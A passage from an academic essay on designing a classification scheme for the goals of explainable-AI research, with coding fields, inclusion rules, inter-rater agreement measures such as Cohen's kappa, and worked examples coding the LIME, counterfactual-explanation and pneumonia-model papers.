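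Part of this disagreement is only about wording, since "surrogate" and "simplification" both refer to a simpler model that imitates the original. But LIME also belongs under feature importance, because its simple model shows how much each feature contributed. Assigning each method to just one category therefore leaves out part of what LIME does.

Differences in vocabulary don't explain every conflict between taxonomies. One taxonomy classes integrated gradients as a gradient-based method and a similar method, DeepLIFT, as one that works by changing the inputs slightly. Another taxonomy reverses these classifications. The two sets of categories are roughly comparable, so the authors must have applied them differently.

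Speith recommends describing each method along several dimensions, such as how it works, what it produces and whether it explains one prediction or the whole model. A method can have more than one label in the same dimension. Speith also wants a searchable database of classified methods. None of the proposed dimensions covers goals, but the same design would also work for goals.

### Starting from the purpose of the classification

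Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) offer a general procedure in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They developed it after examining 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. In 24 of those papers, as far as they could tell, the researchers had simply relied on their own sense of what belonged together.

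The procedure starts by identifying who will use the taxonomy and what they want from it. Researchers then choose a "meta-characteristic", a general description of the features that matter for that purpose. For example, a taxonomy of computers should cover processors and memory if buyers care about processing power, but the user interface and how many applications can run at once if they care about what they can do with the machine.

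If the purpose of classifying XAI research is to find out which goals have evidence behind them, the meta-characteristic could be what an explanation should enable a person to do. This would remove the mixture of categories in the 2019 list. For example, a model's stability wouldn't count as a goal, but helping an engineer predict when the model will become unstable would.

Researchers next set the conditions for stopping, then build the taxonomy in rounds. In each round they either examine a sample of objects and group their features, or propose categories and check them against objects. For XAI goals, it makes sense to start with categories from the existing lists and test them on a random sample of papers. Researchers stop when the latest round has not added, merged or split any categories and the other stopping conditions are met.

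A classification of goals needs stopping conditions that differ in two ways from those Nickerson and colleagues list. They require every category to contain at least one object, but an empty category could be a useful finding, for instance if no paper had tested whether explanations help people contest decisions. None of their conditions checks whether two people would classify the same object the same way. They let researchers add conditions, and agreement between the people who assign the labels should be one of them.

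Nickerson and colleagues want a useful taxonomy rather than the best one, and they think the only sure sign that a taxonomy is useful is that other people use it. The 2019 list did well by that standard, even though later authors changed its definitions.

### What to record about each paper

For a survey of research, the best unit to classify is the paper, rather than the method or the deployed system, because papers are public and two coders can read the same text. A method rarely has only one goal, since a developer can use LIME to debug a network and a bank can use it to satisfy a regulator. A deployed system serves particular people's aims, but outsiders can seldom find out what those aims are. Classifying papers would show what researchers were trying to do, but not everything their methods are good for.

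One paper may need several records. Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026) faced the same problem in *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, which studies reviews that show users don't understand something about an app. Of 2,185 such reviews, 786 contained more than one "explanation need", so the researchers classify each need separately. Coders write down the question the user needs answered, and split a review when answering one question would leave another open.

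People classifying XAI papers by goal could complete the sentence "This explanation should enable [audience] to [goal]." A paper that offers LIME lists to loan officers and counterfactuals to applicants would need two sentences, each with its own record. A single record would not show which goal went with which audience.

Each record would have six fields. They follow Buchholz's questions about topic, audience, method and goal, with the goal divided into Boge's two kinds of aim and a field added for evidence:

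- What is explained: one decision, a whole model, part of a network or something else.
- Audience: the people who should understand it.
- Method: how the researchers produce the explanation.
- Proximate aim: what the audience should come to understand.
- Ultimate aim: what that understanding is for.
- Test offered: what the researchers measured, and on whom.

Every field needs a "not stated" option, and coders should mark anything they infer. Otherwise one survey will count only the goals that researchers name while another counts the goals they seem to have had, and the totals will differ even if everyone reads carefully.

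Leue and colleagues, whose definition leaves the goal to be filled in, distinguish the system that explains from the system it explains. In their example, a phone app might explain why a coffee machine ignored an order. This distinction helps classify newer research in which one language model explains another, because a coder who confuses the two models will get the first field wrong.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which appeared online again in 2026, propose three dimensions for matching explanations to applications. Applied to the refused loan, they would work like this:

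- Source: does the explanation come from the process that made the decision, or from a separate account produced afterwards?
- Depth: does it describe only how the network used the applicant's details, or also how the training data led the network to use them that way?
- Scope: does it justify this refusal, or teach people how the network behaves more generally?

These are kinds of explanation, not goals, so they belong in the fields for method and for what is explained. Goals come in only through the applications. Sheh and Monteath argue, for example, that compliance requires an explanation from the actual decision process, while someone surprised by a service robot may be better off with a plausible account they can follow. The dimensions are also easy to confuse. Sheh and Monteath themselves swap their definitions of "scope" and "depth" when they discuss compliance.

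Software engineers who write requirements for explainable systems ask for similar information. *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) suggests identifying who needs explanations and why, agreeing on a common vocabulary, negotiating conflicts and then classifying the requirements by audience. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) adds that a requirement should specify how to verify that the system meets it, which supports having a field for the test. Both proposals are for teams building a particular system, who can ask people what they meant. Coders classifying papers usually have only the text, so they need stricter definitions.

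### Rules for including and excluding a paper

Coders need a definition of each goal and rules for what doesn't count as that goal. The table gives possible rules for seven goals.

| Goal | Include a paper if the explanation should help someone | Exclude it if |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | Rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong | The researchers only want people to trust the system more |
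| Increased trust | Feel more confident in a system or accept it more readily | The researchers want confidence to depend on how reliable the system is |
| Finding faults | Discover errors in a model | The researchers correct errors without using an explanation |
| Detecting unfair decisions | Find out whether a system treats people unfairly | The researchers only adjust a model to meet a fairness measure |
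| Contesting a decision | Challenge a decision that affects them | The person only wants a different result next time |
| Getting a different result | Change their circumstances so that a later decision goes their way | The person only wants to challenge the original decision |
| Learning about the world | Form or test ideas about the subject the model deals with | The explanation only connects the model's inputs to its outputs |

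Understanding the model belongs in the field for the proximate aim, so it isn't on the list of ultimate aims. If it were, most of the literature would fall under it, as happened with informativeness in 2019.

Coders also need a rule for when to count a goal that a paper mentions. It would be reasonable to count it only if the researchers test whether their explanation serves the goal or give a reason why it would. A remark in the introduction that explanations build trust wouldn't be enough.

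Such rules are easier to apply with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Under the app-review guidelines, "I cannot tell where Settings went after the redesign" counts as an explanation need because the user lacks information. "Please move Settings back" doesn't count because it only expresses a preference.

A paper should be able to have several goals, although this seems to conflict with the formal definition that Nickerson and colleagues give. They define a taxonomy $T$ as a set of $n$ dimensions $D_i$, each with at least two possible characteristics $C_{ij}$:

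$$T=\{D_i,\ i=1,\ldots,n \mid D_i=\{C_{ij},\ j=1,\ldots,k_i;\ k_i\geq 2\}\}$$

Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. If "goal" were a single dimension, a paper about both calibrated trust and unfair decisions would break this rule. Making each goal a separate yes-or-no dimension solves this problem.

Obaidi and colleagues instead allow one main label per dimension for each need in an app review. This makes the totals add up but loses secondary aspects, and they did not test whether allowing several labels would have worked better. The loss would be serious for XAI papers, because a single label per work would have removed 112 of the 246 entries in the 2019 table.

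### Measuring agreement

Before anyone classifies hundreds of papers, at least two people should apply the rules independently to the same sample. Their percentage agreement is a poor guide by itself because it can be high by chance. If two coders each assigned a random 83% of papers to informativeness, its share in the 2019 table, they would still agree on about 72% of papers, because $0.83^2+0.17^2\approx 0.72$.

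Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agree. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the share we would expect if the coders assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In an invented case, two coders judge whether each of 100 papers has trust as a goal:

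| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 papers, so $p_o=0.80$. Each says yes to 30 papers and no to 70, so $p_e=0.30\times 0.30+0.70\times 0.70=0.58$, and

$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx 0.52$$

On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These boundaries are only conventions, but 0.52 is too low for a definition that is supposed to give different readers the same result. Of the 40 papers that at least one coder assigned to trust, both coders agreed on only 20. Published totals would not show this disagreement, because both coders would report that 30% of the papers pursue trust. A survey should therefore publish the goals it assigned to each paper as well as the totals.

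Kappa doesn't show why the coders disagreed, but they can find out if each notes the sentence that led to a yes. If they relied on different sentences, they need a rule about which parts of a paper to consider. If they read the same sentence differently, either the definition or the paper is probably too vague.

Suppose 14 of the 20 disputed papers mention trust only in passing, and each coder accepted a different 7 of them. Both coders would reject all 14 under the rule against passing remarks. They would then agree on 94 papers, and kappa would rise to about 0.83. That figure would overstate how well the rule works, because the coders wrote the rule to fit these papers. They should test it on new papers, preferably with new coders.

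Even a very high kappa wouldn't prove that the definition is good. If coders counted every paper with "trust" in its title, they would agree almost perfectly but learn little about the goals of the work.

### What happened with the app reviews

The app-review project shows that a pilot can improve a classification without removing all the difficulty. Its taxonomy describes each explanation need along four dimensions: whether it concerns an update or a planned change, whether it involves unexpected behaviour, whether it concerns a feature, and which aspect of the system it concerns. Two raters, one of whom had supervised the taxonomy's development, independently applied an early version to 104 reviews.

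The coders agreed on 314 of their 416 labels, or 75%, but gave the same four labels to only 35 reviews. Matching whole records will be even harder in a scheme with six fields. If coders agreed 80% of the time on each field, and the disagreements were independent, they would agree on all six fields in only 26% of records.

The raters mostly disagreed about whether a dimension applied at all, and all 23 disagreements about unexpected behaviour were of this kind. For features, one rater applied the label "Unclarity" to 69 reviews and the other to 46, with 40 in common. Coders in a pilot of XAI goals might well disagree more about whether a paper pursues trust than about which kind of trust it pursues, which is a good reason to write exclusion rules early.

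The researchers then defined the categories more clearly and merged three overlapping feature categories into one, "Feature Confusion". Three trained raters who hadn't helped develop the taxonomy applied the final version to reviews of different apps. The table reports agreement on the final taxonomy as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Dimension | Agreement, early version | Cohen's kappa, early version | Fleiss' kappa, final version |
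|---|---|---|---|
| Updates and planned changes | 97% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Unexpected behaviour | 78% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Software feature | 64% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Aspect of the system | 63% | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The reviews, raters and statistics all differ between the last two columns, so the columns can't be read as before and after. The final figures also cover only the broadest division in each dimension, such as whether a need concerns a feature at all. Obaidi and colleagues accept that they can't tell how much the revision changed reliability. They would need to apply both versions to the same new reviews to find out.

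Merging categories didn't remove the difficulty either. Fleiss' kappa for Feature Confusion was only 0.41, although at least one rater used the label for 1,351 of the 3,185 passages. The raters were labelling needs that the project had already identified and matched, so these figures don't show how often people would find the same needs in a full review. A pilot for XAI papers should start from the whole text, because finding the goal may be the hardest part.

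Rare categories cause a different problem, because kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. For "Meta", a label for needs too vague to place anywhere else, pairs of raters agreed 98% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25 because nearly all of that agreement was that the label didn't apply. A goal such as privacy awareness, with one work in the 2019 table, would produce the same pattern. A pilot therefore needs extra papers on rare goals, and its report should give the raw agreement alongside kappa.

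### Three works coded

The table applies the six fields to the paper that introduced LIME, the paper that proposed counterfactual explanations, and the 2015 study of pneumonia patients.

| Field | Ribeiro and colleagues | Wachter and colleagues | Caruana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is explained | Mainly single predictions | Single decisions | A whole model |
| Audience | People deciding whether to trust a model or prediction | People affected by decisions | Doctors and model developers |
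| Method | Post-hoc, a simple model near one case | Post-hoc, a small change that would alter the result | Transparent model |
| Proximate aim | See which features influenced a prediction | Know what would have led to another decision | See how each feature raises or lowers risk |
| Ultimate aim | Calibrated trust, finding faults | Contesting a decision, getting a different result | Finding faults |
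| Test offered | Experiments with people, including choosing the better of two classifiers | No experiment with people | Accuracy on past patients and examples of suspicious patterns |

Coders could still disagree about several of these entries. Sheh and Monteath cite the LIME paper as an attempt to examine a model "for the purpose of increasing trust", which would put it under increased trust. Calibrated trust fits better, because one of the paper's main examples is a classifier that people should reject. But choosing between two classifiers is different from knowing when to follow a classifier's predictions. The rule for calibrated trust should state whether the category covers the decision to use a model at all.

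For counterfactuals, it is hard to decide how much argument a goal needs before it counts. Wachter and colleagues give reasons why their explanations would help people contest decisions or obtain different ones, so both goals pass the rule. A coder who agrees with Buchholz that counterfactuals are bad advice for reapplying should still include the goal of getting a different result, because the field records what the researchers were aiming for, not whether the evidence shows they achieved it.

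In the pneumonia study, finding a fault lets developers repair the model, which leads to better treatment and saves lives. Coders have to decide which of these results to count as the study's aim. If they always chose the last, nearly every medical paper would have the same ultimate aim. They could instead choose the first result beyond understanding the model, which here is finding the fault. This result may come earlier than Boge's ultimate aim, but it separates the papers better and is easier to test.

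Coders would also have to decide whether the suspicious patterns count as a test, because the study didn't measure how reliably doctors find such faults. The field that records tests should therefore distinguish examples from experiments. Otherwise, a table of the results will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Whether one scheme would hide real differences

Afroogh and colleagues, who consider the goals of XAI too different for one field, could object that a shared scheme would make XAI look more unified than it is. For example, a broad category of trust would include both projects that persuade customers to accept a system and projects that teach pilots when to override one.

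Separate fields answer much of this objection, because the records would show that the two projects have different audiences, aims and tests. Similarly, *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes every XAI method using the same five roles, such as interpreting the data or interpreting the model's output, but also records the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim. Zhong did the coding alone, so the result shows that a common format can preserve differences between methods, but not that other people would fill it in the same way.

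The objection applies more strongly to the list of goals itself. If the list had no category for contesting decisions, research on that goal would be classified under fairness or not at all. The scheme also has to allow "understanding only" as an ultimate aim. Otherwise coders would have to invent a practical purpose for the kind of curiosity-driven research that Bau defends.

Specialists will want their own categories. In the app-review taxonomy, people can add subcategories for a particular application, but they can't remove, rename or move the main ones. A similar rule for XAI would keep results comparable, but it would sometimes override a field's own vocabulary. Braham and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it behaves consistently for similar inputs, and coders would have to classify their work by that meaning rather than by the word "trustworthy". If coders also recorded the researchers'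 own term, readers could check the classification.

Speith accepts that taxonomies made for different purposes will differ, and relates this to explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that more than one kind of explanation can be legitimate. Researchers could likewise share the records without agreeing on how to group them. An auditor might group them by audience and a funder by the test offered, and neither would have to reread all the papers.
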